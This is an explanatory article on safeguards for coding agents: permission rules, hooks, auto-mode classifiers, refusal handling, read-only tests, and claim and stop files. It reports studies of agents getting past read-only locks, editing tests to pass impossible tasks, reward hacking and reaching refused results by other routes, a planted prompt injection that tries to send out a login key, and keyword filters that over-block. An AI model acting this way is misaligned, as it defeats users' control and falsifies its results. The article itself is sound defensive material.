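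An allowlist can also be unsafe if its rules are too broad. Some programs run other commands, for example inside a project's prepared environment, so a broad allow rule for one of them permits anything it can run. Anthropic advises naming both the outer program and the inner command. For instance, `Bash(devbox run npm test)` permits only the tests. Claude Code also warns at startup if an allow rule has an asterisk in place of the Git subcommand, because such a rule permits far more than its author probably intended.

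### Over-blocking

AnovaX, an experimental voice assistant that operates a desktop computer, is an extreme case of a denylist blocking legitimate requests. In *AnovaX*, Sinha (2026) describes how a language model turns each request into a plan of up to eight steps, such as opening an application and typing into it. Before any step runs, a program searches the user's words and all the text in the plan for about thirty forbidden patterns, including `rm -rf`, `sudo` (which runs a command with administrator rights) and the plain word "password". If the program finds a single match, it rejects the whole plan, and the user hears a one-line refusal.

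A request to open Notepad and type "change the wifi password on Friday" would therefore fail, and so would a web search for advice on choosing a password. This crude filtering is partly justified because AnovaX types without checking what is on the screen. It can't determine whether the words will go into a note or into a command window, where some of the forbidden phrases would delete files.

Sinha tested thirteen kinds of request, one of which AnovaX was supposed to refuse. The harmless examples were things like opening YouTube and searching for recipes. None seems to contain a forbidden word, so the test doesn't show how often the check rejects a reasonable request. Sinha relies mainly on an allowlist of eleven tools, none of which runs a shell command directly, and calls the keyword list "belt-and-suspenders". Banning an everyday word doesn't seem worth such a minor benefit.

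Rejecting the whole plan is easier to defend than dropping only the forbidden step, which would let the other steps run and could leave the task half done. Refusing a whole compound command, as Claude Code does, has the same advantage.

Keyword searches cause even more trouble for coding agents, which write about commands as well as running them. Suppose a check refuses any command containing `rm -rf`. An agent removes an unsafe deletion from a build script and then requests:

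```
git commit -m "Remove rm -rf from build script"
```

The check blocks the commit, even though the change makes the project safer. Claude Code's `Bash(rm *)` rule wouldn't block it, because the rule has to match from the start of a command and this command starts with `git`.

Small errors in a pattern can also block too much. In Claude Code, a space before a final asterisk affects which commands a rule matches. Without the space, a rule like `Bash(su*)`, meant to stop the agent from switching to another user account, also blocks `sum`, which computes a checksum. This mistake is easy to find because the agent reports a refusal that makes no sense.

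### Hooks that inspect a command before it runs

A hook is a script the user writes, so it can enforce rules that a pattern can't express, such as allowing deletions inside the project but nowhere else. Claude Code runs this kind of hook just before a tool call, at a point called PreToolUse.

Anthropic sets out how the exchange works. Claude Code starts the user's script and passes it a description of the call, including the tool's name, the full command and the current folder. The script replies with a short structured message or with its exit code, a number that every program returns when it ends. In outline, a hook for the rule above looks like this:

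```
read the description of the tool call
if the command deletes files and any of them are outside the project:
    write "Deletion outside the project: ask the user first" as the error
    exit with code 2
exit with code 0
```

A hook that exits with code 2 blocks the call, and the model receives the error message. If the hook exits with code 0 and no message, the call still has to pass the ordinary permission rules. A hook can also explicitly approve a call, which skips the prompt to the user, but the deny and ask rules still apply.

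By default, a hook that breaks lets the call continue:

| What happens to the hook | Default | With `onFailure` set to `block` |
|---|---|---|
| exits with code 2 | call blocked | call blocked |
| exits with code 0 and no message | call continues to the permission rules | same |
| crashes or exits with code 1 | call continues | call blocked |
| never starts, because its path is wrong | call continues | call blocked |
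| runs out of time | call continues | call blocked |

This is the opposite of a fail-safe default. It makes sense for a hook that only keeps a log, since few users would want a logging fault to halt the agent, but it is the wrong choice for a guard. Programs conventionally use code 1 to report failure, so a script's author may easily assume that it blocks the call. Claude Code displays an error notice, but nobody is there to read it during an unattended run.

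The `onFailure` setting, available from version 2.1.295, fixes this. With the setting on, a mistyped path blocks every command that the hook should have checked, so the user finds the mistake almost at once. Anthropic suggests testing the setting by leaving the script missing and asking Claude Code to run a harmless command, which it should refuse.

Anthropic's example hook looks for `rm -rf`. To save time, Claude Code starts the script only when one of the commands in the call matches `rm *`, so the commit message above wouldn't trigger it. In Anthropic's walkthrough, the hook blocks the deletion of `/tmp/build`, a temporary folder, which developers on a real project would probably want to permit. Anthropic describes the filter that starts the script as best-effort, and recommends permission rules over hooks for a hard ban. Hooks are therefore best used for decisions that need some logic.

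Sailthru's *Leash*, a public hook for Claude Code, OpenCode and two other agents, allows or blocks a deletion depending on where the target is. The agent can delete `node_modules`, a folder of downloaded libraries that is easy to restore, if the folder is inside the project, but it can't use the same program to delete the user's Documents folder. *Leash* works out where each path really leads by following shortcuts in the file system and changes of folder earlier in the same command line. It also permits deletions in the temporary area, such as removing `/tmp/build`.

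Leash blocks some operations regardless of location. These are formatting a disk and running Git commands that overwrite shared history or discard uncommitted work. The ban on discarding uncommitted work also prevents an agent from undoing its own failed edit with Git's usual commands. The agent can still use `git stash`, which sets the changes aside and keeps them recoverable. A ban is much less disruptive when there is a reversible alternative, and the refusal message should name that alternative, as OpenAI advises for Codex's rules.

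Hooks add too little delay to notice. Sailthru reports about 31 milliseconds per tool call in Claude Code, nearly all of it spent starting a separate program, and about 0.02 milliseconds in OpenCode, where Leash runs inside the agent's own process. Sailthru puts the slowdown at under 0.3% of the total response time, which is roughly right for a ten-second model call, but 31 milliseconds is about 1.6% of a two-second call.

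Leash still has to infer a command's effect before the command runs, and it checks only the tools that the harness routes through it. Sailthru calls it "not a complete sandbox" and recommends combining it with a container or restricted user permissions.

### Rules for a single task

A permanent rule file has to suit every task, so it permits more than any one task needs. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CLAWGUARD*, present a system that writes new rules for each task. It prepares them in three steps:

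1. The operator sets fixed base rules, such as a ban on reading stored credentials. No later rule can override them.
2. Before the agent uses any tool, the model receives the user's request and proposes rules for this task. They cover commands, file locations and network addresses.
3. The user reviews the proposed rules, edits them if necessary and confirms them.

The second step happens before the model has read any web page or outside file, so an attacker's text can't influence the rules.

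During the task, ClawGuard checks every command, file path and network address in a tool call. It refuses an item that matches a denylist, permits one that matches an allowlist and treats anything else as ambiguous. A command that appears to disguise its contents also counts as ambiguous. The strictest result applies to the whole call, so one forbidden path is enough to block it. ClawGuard holds an ambiguous call until the user decides, and blocks it if no answer arrives in time.

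Zhao and colleagues illustrate this with a request to summarise three blog posts and save the result in a reports folder. The task's rules permit fetching pages from that site and writing to that folder, but forbid all shell commands. The third post contains a planted instruction to send the user's private login key to another server. The agent follows it by requesting a shell command. ClawGuard refuses the request because the task allows no shell commands and, independently, because the base rules protect the folder that holds the key. The agent then writes the summary as planned, and the user sees no further questions.

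They tested the system with five models on attacks hidden in tools and in skill files, which are add-on instructions that an agent loads. These are the average shares of attacks that failed:

| Set of attacks | Without ClawGuard | With ClawGuard |
|---|---|---|
| SkillInject | 56.7% | 86.7% |
| MCPTox | 62.1% | 89.5% |
| MCPSecurityBench | 75.9% | 94.2% |

The weakest model, DeepSeek-V3.2, benefited most. Attacks in MCPTox succeeded against it 66.4% of the time without ClawGuard and 16.4% with it. Even the weaker models had an unprotected resistance rate of at least 92.8% against attacks in ordinary web pages and files. Zhao and colleagues say that ClawGuard raised the rate to 100% for every model, although their detailed results include one figure of 99.1%.

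These numbers show ClawGuard at its strictest, because the test setup automatically refused every call for which the agent would have asked for approval. A real user would approve some of those calls, including a few bad ones. ClawGuard also removes secrets from tool calls and uses a model to screen skill files, so the results aren't due to the task rules alone. The tests used deliberate attacks, but task rules should also help with accidents that fall outside the task, such as an agent changing a database when the user asked for a new button. They help less when the task itself involves deleting things.

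Coding is a harder case than summarising blog posts, because few coding tasks are possible without a shell and it is hard to predict which commands a repair will need before looking at the project. If the agent discovers an unfamiliar test program halfway through, it is unclear whether the rules allow running it, so somebody has to approve the call. Zhao and colleagues report no loss of performance on three ordinary sets of tasks, one of them coding, so these difficulties may matter less than they seem. Task rules probably work best for narrow, recurring jobs, such as a nightly update of a project's libraries, because the user can correct the rules after the first run and reuse them.

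## Approval, automated review and what follows a refusal

Any rule file leaves some commands undecided. The harness can ask the user to approve or refuse such a command, or send it to a second model for review. Claude Code asked the user by default until August 2026, when Anthropic made automated review, called auto mode, the default on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans. According to Anthropic, interactive sessions in the terminal and VS Code now start in auto mode on every plan in current versions.

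### Approval prompts and approval fatigue

An approval prompt helps only if the user reads it and can tell what the command will do. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are harmless, and a careful reviewer would also approve nearly all of them, so the high rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, but they may do so for many reasons besides safety.

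How often people turn off permission prompts is better evidence of approval fatigue, the tendency to stop examining prompts after seeing many of them. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have run Claude Code in the mode that skips permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions start in the mode that skips prompts.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the actions ran without a prompt because the user had approved everything in advance. In 31, the prompt showed the command but not its effect on the files. A prompt for `python3 setup.py`, for example, looks routine, but approving it runs whatever the script contains, which the user can't learn by reading the prompt more carefully.

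### How auto mode combines with fixed rules

In auto mode, a classifier (here a second language model that decides whether to allow or block an action) takes the user's place at most prompts. The fixed rules still act first. Suppose a user denies `Bash(rm *)`, asks about `Bash(git push *)`, and allows `Bash(npm test)` and `Bash(python*)`:

| Command | Manual mode | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| `rm -rf build` | refused | refused |
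| `git push origin main` | asks the user | asks the user |
| `npm test` | runs | runs |
| `python migrate.py` | runs | classifier decides |
| `terraform destroy` (tears down servers) | asks the user | classifier decides |

The fourth row differs because Claude Code's auto mode suspends allow rules broad enough to let arbitrary code run. Such a rule would let the most potentially damaging commands bypass the classifier. The rule stays in the settings file and applies again when the user switches to another mode.

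Narrow allow rules stay in force, so a command with a harmful argument can still bypass the classifier if a rule permits it. Anthropic offers a setting, `classifyAllShell`, that suspends all shell allow rules in auto mode but adds a short wait to each command. Read-only actions and most file edits inside the project also skip the classifier.

The classifier receives the user's messages, the agent's tool calls and the contents of CLAUDE.md, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that this stops the agent from arguing for a bad action and keeps text planted in a file away from the classifier. Without that information, though, the classifier can't always check where a detail came from, such as the identifier of a job the agent wants to cancel. A similar feature in Codex, described in OpenAI's *Auto-review*, reviews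 requests to act outside the sandbox. Its reviewer receives tool output and can run read-only checks, so it has more evidence but also more exposure to planted text.

Claude Code's classifier follows rules written in plain language. The user can lift many of its blocks by asking for the exact action. "Clean up the repo" doesn't authorise a force-push, which overwrites shared Git history, but "force-push this branch" does. The user can't lift a separate group of hard denials, which by default covers sending code or secrets to outsiders.

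A restriction typed in conversation, such as "don't push", also counts as a reason to block. Compacting the conversation can remove that restriction, so Anthropic recommends a deny rule for anything that needs a hard guarantee.

### The 1,053-tester study

Anthropic's main evidence for the new default is an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, hired through a research vendor, who did coding work in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the command did no damage.

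The testers refused the command 143 times (13.6%), and auto mode blocked the same commands 937 times (89%). Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to fill in the whole table:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the user and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, six more than the classifier alone. Users caught 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it missed, so the two tended to miss the same ones. Asking a tired user to check everything the classifier allows would therefore add little.

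Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands shown early in a session but only about 5% of those shown after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's detection rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people, but the decline is consistent with approval fatigue.

The testers probably did worse than developers on a real project would, because they had no code or data of their own at risk and so had less reason to read each prompt. People did much better in a different setting in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), where 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and purchases. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who reviewed every action blocked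 59.6% of those seven. In another group, a model approved eight routine actions and passed the other ten to the participant, including all seven that should have been blocked. That group blocked 53.9% of the seven, so fewer prompts did not produce better decisions.

These participants read plain descriptions, saw only a few prompts and had no task besides reviewing them. Some of the seven actions were mild, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight. The results suggest that 13.6% is not a fixed human limit, but they don't show that developers would catch 60% of dangerous shell commands.

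Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, because agents that stop less often do more work for its customers. *Running auto mode in production*, a company article (Vorwerck, 2026), reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. The announcement of the study doesn't list the planted commands. It also doesn't give a false-alarm rate for the same sessions, which matters because a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Such overblocking is unlikely, since in Anthropic's earlier tests the classifier blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by employees. But in those tests it also missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions that agents had attempted in real sessions, which suggests that the planted commands were easier to spot.

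The announcement's second comparison is weaker. Anthropic had a model grade sessions that its safety systems had already flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. But the manual sessions may have involved more dangerous tasks, because users choose their mode and some go back to manual review for their riskiest work. Vorwerck quotes an engineer at the software company Gusto who checks every call by hand when working on live infrastructure.

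An independent test found a smaller benefit. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran agents on 682 tasks in which a reasonable-looking request could lead to harm. Harm occurred in 19.7% of tasks with no approval step and 14.8% with auto mode. They used a different company's model as the classifier, and the agent without approval ran in a different harness, so the results don't measure the product Anthropic ships. The harm rates also reflect more than blocking, because many of these agents avoided the harm without being blocked.

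Anthropic's study supports the conclusion that the classifier recognises plainly dangerous commands much better than people who click "approve" without paying attention. It doesn't show that the classifier does better than a careful engineer, and Anthropic still recommends personal review for high-stakes changes to production systems.

### What an 11% miss rate implies

A classifier that blocks 89% of dangerous commands lets 11% through. If misses were independent, the chance that at least one of five dangerous commands would run is

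1 − 0.89⁵ ≈ 44%

Misses are probably not independent, because one cause can produce several. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something in the session as consent. For example, a user might have written "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed change to a project), and the classifier treated this as consent to a force-push. The sentence remains in the conversation, so it can cause the same mistake with the next command. Wu and colleagues describe another shared cause. A reviewer that checks only the text of a command can't detect harm hidden in the program the command starts, and may miss that harm every time the agent runs the program.

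Shared causes make misses cluster. In the extreme case, the classifier would miss all five commands 11% of the time and block all five the rest of the time. On average, 0.55 of the five commands run, whether or not misses cluster. As long as each command has an 11% chance of passing, the chance that at least one runs is between 11% and 55%. That range may not hold if the agent changes its request after a block, because the new version may be more or less likely to pass.

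The rate itself is just as uncertain. With the 17% from Anthropic's real cases, the independent calculation gives 61%. None of these figures measures the risk of an ordinary session, because most sessions contain no dangerous command.

A deny rule blocks every command it matches, so it is still the better tool for commands the user can name in advance. Vorwerck reports that engineers at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, deny recursive deletion (removing a folder and everything in it) and leave less predictable cases to auto mode.

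### Strike counts for refused actions

An agent could keep requesting actions that the reviewer blocks, so Claude Code and Codex both count refusals.

After three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code pauses auto mode and goes back to asking the user for approval. If the user approves the action, auto mode resumes. Users can't change either threshold. Codex interrupts the agent's work on a user request after three denials in a row, or 10 in the last 50 reviews, within that request.

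The table shows when each rule first triggers, assuming that the reviewer considers every action and that an approval breaks a run of refusals:

| Pattern of decisions | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| every action refused | 3rd action | 3rd action |
| two refused, one approved, repeated | 29th action | 14th action |
| one refused, five approved, repeated | 115th action | never |

Codex reacts sooner to frequent refusals but allows occasional ones indefinitely. Claude Code keeps a running total, so either pattern eventually reaches its limit of 20. Chance false alarms will rarely trigger it, since 20 of them would take about 5,000 tool calls at the measured rate of 0.4%. Anthropic says repeated blocks usually mean that the classifier lacks information about the user's systems, such as which servers belong to the company, so three blocks in a row need not mean that the agent is misbehaving.

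#### When nobody is there to answer

Returning to manual approval works only if somebody can answer the prompt. In an open terminal, the prompt can wait for the user, but a script that runs Claude Code in print mode normally has nobody to ask. Anthropic's original design ended the process in that case. According to Anthropic's current documentation, the blocked action doesn't run, but the agent keeps working. The strike count therefore no longer stops an unattended run, so the run needs a turn limit or dollar cap to guarantee that it ends.

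Codex's rule is safer here because the interruption doesn't depend on anyone answering. A team that runs Claude Code overnight could build something similar with a hook that runs whenever the classifier denies an action. The hook could count denials, and the script that started the agent could end the run after the third.

Since version 2.1.302, print mode also starts in Manual mode by default instead of auto mode. Claude Code then refuses any call that needs approval unless an allow rule, a hook or the developer's own approval program permits it.

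In auto mode, Claude Code's terminal prompt for the most destructive deletions, such as removing the user's home directory, has a two-minute countdown. If nobody answers, Claude Code refuses the command and the session continues. After three unanswered prompts, it immediately refuses further deletions of this kind until the user sends a new message.

Claude Code also refuses an action if the reviewing server returns no decision. This default is fail-safe, unlike the one for a broken hook. Codex distinguishes timeouts from denials and tells the agent that a timeout is not evidence that the action is unsafe.

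### What a refusal should tell the model

Agents seldom give up when they aren't told why an action was refused, and they can waste a lot of time on it. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) tested 12 coding agents on computers where the operating system restricted network access, file changes and administrator rights. The agents received only ordinary error messages. On tasks that remained solvable, success fell from 72.5% to 65.1%. Timeouts rose from 12.0% to 16.4% of runs and wrong solutions from 12.8% to 15.5%, while early stops barely changed (2.4% to 2.7%).

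Telling an agent why an action was refused helps somewhat. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) compared a bare denial with one that named the violated rule and added a hint about how to satisfy it, such as asking the customer to confirm an exchange. The fuller message reduced blocked calls from 983 to 719, and agents recovered 48 actions after a denial, up from 34. Task success rose for four of the five models but fell for the largest, from 75.9% to 71.2%. The tests used fairly small Qwen models on customer-service tasks, with one run per task, so the evidence for coding agents is only indirect.

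The wording of a denial also affects safety. In *From Denial to Detour*, Lian, Tsai and colleagues (2026) found that most models were far more likely to reach the refused result anyway when the denial came with advice on how to continue. Removing that advice greatly reduced this, and the models recovered from ordinary faults almost as well as before. The harness in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) adds notes to a denial saying that the agent may try other tools and that the decision belongs to the user. The note about other tools seems unwise without a warning that the refused result is still off limits.

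After a denial, OpenAI's Codex gives the agent the reviewer's reason and tells it not to pursue the same outcome by other means. The agent may continue only with a materially safer alternative. Otherwise, it must stop and ask the user. These instructions are part of the prompt, so the strike count is still needed in case the agent ignores them.

A refusal can still suggest a specific alternative if the alternative avoids the harm the rule is meant to prevent, as `git stash` does for uncommitted work. In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, a database update would also have deleted three tables. Their system detected this by running the command in a disposable copy, and gave the expected data loss and lack of a backup as its reason for refusing. The agent then backed up the database and ran only the update.

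#### Continuing or stopping at once

Ending the run at the first refusal would be simpler, but a single false alarm would then stop a harmless run. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4% per call, a run of 100 harmless calls has about a 33% chance of at least one false block. If the agent can continue, it loses only one retry to the same mistake. Agents can often do useful work after a correct refusal too. In OpenAI's internal use, they found an acceptable solution after more than half of denials, according to Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*.

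The argument for stopping after a refusal is that every further attempt gives the reviewer another chance to make a mistake. If each attempt at the same harmful result has an independent 11% chance of passing, allowing three attempts raises the chance of harm from 11% to about 30%. That increase is hard to justify when the harm would be irreversible. A sensible compromise is to let the agent continue after most refusals but pause the run at the first one that involves production data, credentials or shared history.

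Some refusals are wrong, and the user then needs a way to overrule them. Yan's collection of public incidents includes three in which a tool blocked an action that the user had clearly authorised and gave the user no way to proceed. In a related case, the tool rejected a review that the user had agreed to, because the consent arrived through another task's output and not directly from the user. Claude Code lists recent denials and lets the user mark one for retry. In Codex, the user can approve one exact action for one retry, but the reviewer considers it again and can still refuse.

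## Lock files, protected paths and stop files

A user often cares more about one particular file, such as a specification that the agent must follow, than about which commands the agent runs. Developers protect such a file with a lock, but they also use "lock" for a marker that reserves a task for one of several agents. A related device, the stop file, ends the run if it is present. All three are unrelated to package managers' dependency lockfiles, such as `package-lock.json`, which record the exact versions of the libraries a project uses.

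### Files the agent may not change

In 2024 Bolt.new, a service that builds web applications in the browser, let users lock files so that its agent couldn't rewrite them. The blog post *AI Can't Touch This* collects some early reactions. Matthew Skelton warned of repeating the trouble with file locking in Visual SourceSafe, an old version-control system. Matthias Lubken wanted hints of varying strictness, such as "avoid changes" and "refactor when possible". A harness can only permit an edit, refuse it or ask the user, so most of those hints would have to remain prompt rules.

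Claude Code's equivalent is a deny rule on a path. The deny rule `Edit(tests/**)` blocks edits in any folder named `tests`, at any depth below the current folder, but the same pattern in an allow rule covers only the top-level `tests` folder. A deny rule applies to a symlink (a shortcut to another file) if either the symlink or its target matches, while an allow rule applies only if both match. Claude Code also accepts `Write(tests/**)`, but according to Anthropic that rule never matches an edit.

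Claude Code normally runs extra checks before writing to some paths, such as `.git` and `.claude`, but the mode that skips permission prompts also skips them for these paths. The `.git` folder holds the project's history. The `.claude` folder holds settings that include the deny rules, so an agent with free access to it could lift its own limits.

#### A harness rule and a read-only permission

*Ring-0 by Default* (2026), which compares coding agents with operating systems, found that agents restrict file access for each tool rather than for each running program (process). Gemini CLI checks the path in its file tool's code and Claude Code asks the user, while Codex relies on the operating system's sandbox in its default and editing modes.

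A Claude Code deny rule covers the built-in editing tools, shell commands that Claude Code recognises as changing files, and redirected output. It doesn't cover a script that opens the file directly. The operating system checks a file's read-only permission whenever an ordinary process, such as a running script, tries to open the file for writing.

An agent normally runs under the user's account, and a file's owner can change its permissions, so the agent can undo a read-only permission on the user's files. The protection is much stronger if a different account owns both the file and the folder that contains it.

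| | Harness deny rule | Read-only, agent's account owns the file | Read-only, another account owns file and folder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit with the agent's own tool | refused | refused | refused |
| Write by a script | not covered | refused | refused |
| Can the agent's account lift the lock? | only by changing the settings | yes | no |
| What the model receives | a refusal, which can include a reason | a bare error | a bare error |

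When the sandbox is on, Claude Code adds the paths from its permission rules to the sandbox's configuration, so those rules also restrict scripts started from the shell.

Another option is to take away the shell. In *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026), agents that write documentation may edit only within declared folders. The harness simplifies each path before comparing it with the permitted ones, so `docs/../src/main.py` counts as a file in `src`. These agents have no shell, so they can't change files through shell commands, which editing rules cover least well. The design doesn't apply the path check to its coding agents, which do have a shell.

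Harness rules and file permissions can't depend on why a program opens a file. *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not* (2026) reports this problem from an attempt to let a compiler use source files that the agent wasn't supposed to see. At the file itself, the compiler's read and the agent's read look the same. Write locks have the same limitation, since a user may want a formatter to update a file that the agent must leave alone.

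#### How agents respond to a locked file

Agents often treat a read-only error as a fault to repair. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) tested three models on 100 real Claude Code sessions, each cut off partway through. A second model then played the user and made up the results of tool calls. The agent needed to edit a particular file, but the edit failed with a read-only error. The agent tried to get past the lock in 87 to 94 of the 100 sessions, depending on the model.

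They then repeated the test with a rule in the project's instructions against editing read-only files or changing their permissions. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped acting against the lock entirely, but Kimi K3 still did so in 13 sessions. The prompt rule worked much better here than in the study of contribution rules, where agents mostly ignored bans that conflicted with the task.

The high rates without a written rule probably overstate how often agents knowingly defy a lock, because an unexplained error looks like a broken permission and no real file was at stake. A user who locks a file should still write down that the lock is deliberate. The note by itself is only advice, as Dhuri concluded about rules files generally, so the agent's account should also be unable to remove the lock.

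### Reading a file before writing it

A milder kind of lock lets the agent change a file only after reading it. *ADR 02*, a design record for a small coding agent, describes a harness that lists every file the agent has read in the session. If the agent tries to edit a file that isn't on the list, the tool returns an error. This prevents the agent from overwriting a file without knowing what was in it.

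The list shows that the agent once read the file, but not that the file is still the same. Suppose the agent reads a settings file in turn 3, the user corrects a line in turn 10, and the agent writes out its own version of the whole file in turn 12. The file is on the list, so the harness permits the write and the user's correction disappears. Storing a hash of what the agent read catches this:

```
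when the agent reads a file:
    seen[file] = hash(contents)
when the agent writes to an existing file:
    if the file is not in seen:
        refuse: "Read the file first"
    if hash(current contents) differs from seen[file]:
        refuse: "The file has changed; read it again"
    write the new contents
    seen[file] = hash(new contents)
```

*Ring-0 by Default* says that updates to an agent's stored notes carry no version unless the file tool adds one, so the harness has to track versions. Compaction can remove a file's contents from the agent's context while the file stays on its list of files already read. Clearing that list after compaction would force the agent to read the file again.

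### Experiments with read-only tests

Tests are an obvious thing to lock, because an agent can make a failing test pass by changing the test. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured how often agents pass tests by violating the written specification. It altered the tests for 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified so that they contradicted the specification and no agent could satisfy both. The instructions told agents not to modify the tests and to stop and report any that were flawed. On the version with directly contradictory tests, GPT-5 still passed 54% of the tasks and Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50%.

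The researchers then compared three levels of access. Hiding the tests cut violations almost to zero, but the agents also solved fewer of the original, solvable tasks. Making the tests read-only restored that performance and still prevented agents from gaining anything by editing them. Agents could still commit other kinds of violation, so the benefit depended on the model. Claude models and Qwen3-Coder committed more than 79% of their violations by editing tests, while OpenAI's models used a wider mix of methods. For Opus 4.1, blocking all test edits would cut the violation rate from 50% to about 10% at best, assuming the agent didn't switch to another method.

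Agents in this experiment could edit the "read-only" tests, but the harness restored the originals before scoring. The experiment therefore measures how well a lock protects the final result, and doesn't show how agents react when a write fails.

Letting agents end the task by flagging it for a human helped some models more. GPT-5's rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but Opus 4.1 improved much less.

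Newer models may make a lock on tests less useful. In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) gave Claude 5.5 models impossible versions of short programming problems, with tests that the agents could edit. Sonnet passed 39 of 180, Opus 5 of 180 and Haiku 2 of 120. None of the passing runs left an edited test behind, so a lock would probably have prevented none of them. Changing the prompt did help. On 60 of the tasks, telling Sonnet that an AI reviewer would read the transcript cut violations from 22 to 8, and a one-sentence ban on the behaviour cut them to 1. These were single-file problems, though, and Zhong and colleagues had found far fewer violations on such problems than in large projects, so Ghosh's results don't show that current agents leave the tests alone in a real codebase.

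Restricting access to files other than the tests can also help. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) ran 13 models on multi-step tasks where dishonest shortcuts were available. Restricting the environment in several ways cut the rate of shortcuts from 6.5% to 0.8% without lowering task success. Reducing file access alone cut the rate by 36.9%, so most of the reduction depended on the other restrictions too.

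For an ordinary project, the most dependable arrangement is to run the final tests from a copy the agent can't reach. *Maco-RL* (2026), which trains coding agents, isolates the protected test files and restores them so an agent's edits can't affect its score. A team can do the same by taking the tests from the main branch before checking the agent's work. If the task requires new tests, a person should review them separately.

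### Reserving a task for one agent

When several agents share a list of jobs, two of them may start the same one, such as fixing the login page. A common solution is a claim file. Before starting a job, an agent checks for a file with the job's name and creates it if there is none.

| Moment | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | looks for `claims/fix-login`; finds nothing | |
| 2 | | looks for `claims/fix-login`; finds nothing |
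| 3 | creates the file | |
| 4 | | creates the file, replacing A's |
| 5 | starts work | starts work |

Both agents followed the rule, but both are now doing the same job because there is a gap between checking for the lock file and creating it. In an ordinary program that gap may last microseconds, but if the model checks in one tool call and creates the file in the next, the gap includes a whole model call, which can take many seconds.

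The remedy is atomic creation, a single operation that creates the claim only if it doesn't already exist and otherwise fails. No other agent can get in between. UT Austin's *Parallel subagents*, a set of lecture slides, uses `mkdir`, the standard command for making a folder, because it fails if the folder is already there. In outline:

```
if mkdir claims/fix-login succeeds:
    run the agent in its own worktree
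    move the claim to the "done" folder
otherwise:
    pick another task
```

If A and B run this at the same moment, the operating system lets only one `mkdir` succeed, and the other agent moves on. The script makes the claim before the agent starts, so the claim doesn't depend on the model running the command.

#### Sixteen agents and a C compiler

Agents on separate machines can use Git for the same purpose. In early 2026, Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* described an Anthropic experiment in which 16 agents wrote a compiler of about 100,000 lines. The work took nearly 2,000 sessions over two weeks and cost just under $20,000. Each agent worked in its own container. To claim a task, it wrote a text file, such as `parse_if_statement.txt`, to a folder called `current_tasks`, then uploaded the file to a shared repository.

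Git normally rejects an upload that isn't based on the latest shared version. If A uploads its claim first, B has to download A's changes before trying again, and finds that both have created a file with the same name. B then picks another task. This works only if the files' contents differ, since Git merges identical files without reporting a conflict. The UT Austin version of the scheme avoids that problem by writing the agent's name in the file.

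Claims stopped agents from choosing the same named task, but they didn't make the tasks independent, and merge conflicts were frequent. When the agents moved on to compiling the Linux kernel, all 16 hit the same bug, fixed it separately and overwrote one another's changes. Carlini solved this by compiling most of the kernel with GCC, an established compiler, and giving the new compiler a different random selection of files each time, so that each agent had different bugs to fix.

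The UT Austin slides give a test for such conflicts. If *W* is the set of files that a task writes and *R* the set it reads, tasks A and B are independent only when

W_A ∩ (R_B ∪ W_B) = ∅ and W_B ∩ (R_A ∪ W_A) = ∅

Neither task may write a file that the other reads or writes. This test requires knowing the files in advance, which is hard when nobody has found the bug yet. According to the slides, two tasks can also depend on the same changing design even when their files differ.

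#### Stale locks

If an agent crashes or reaches its turn limit before removing its claim file, the file stays in place as a stale lock, and no other agent takes the job. One of Carlini's agents accidentally shut down the shell that was running it, which ended its loop. Any claim it held at that moment would have stayed in place.

The script that starts the agent can remove the claim when the run ends, even if it ends in an error. The UT Austin script, as printed, moves every claim to the "done" folder without checking whether the run succeeded, so a version for real use should check the result first. The clean-up can't run if the machine loses power.

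An expiry time deals with that case. The harness might renew the claim every minute, and other agents might treat it as abandoned after five minutes without a renewal. Carlini notes that Claude can't tell time, so the harness should renew the claim instead of the agent.

Expiry brings back some risk of duplicate work, because a silent agent may only be slow. If A's computer goes to sleep for ten minutes, B can take over the job, and A will carry on when the computer wakes. The harness should therefore confirm that A still holds the claim before accepting its changes. Taking over an expired claim must also be atomic, or two agents could find it expired and both take it. A simpler option is to have one supervising program clear expired claims.

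### Stop files

A stop file lets a user end an unattended run without finding the right window or process. The user creates a file with an agreed name, such as `STOP`, and the harness ends the run when it detects the file. The harness has to do the checking. Asking the model to look for the file is only a prompt rule, and a busy agent may not look for hours.

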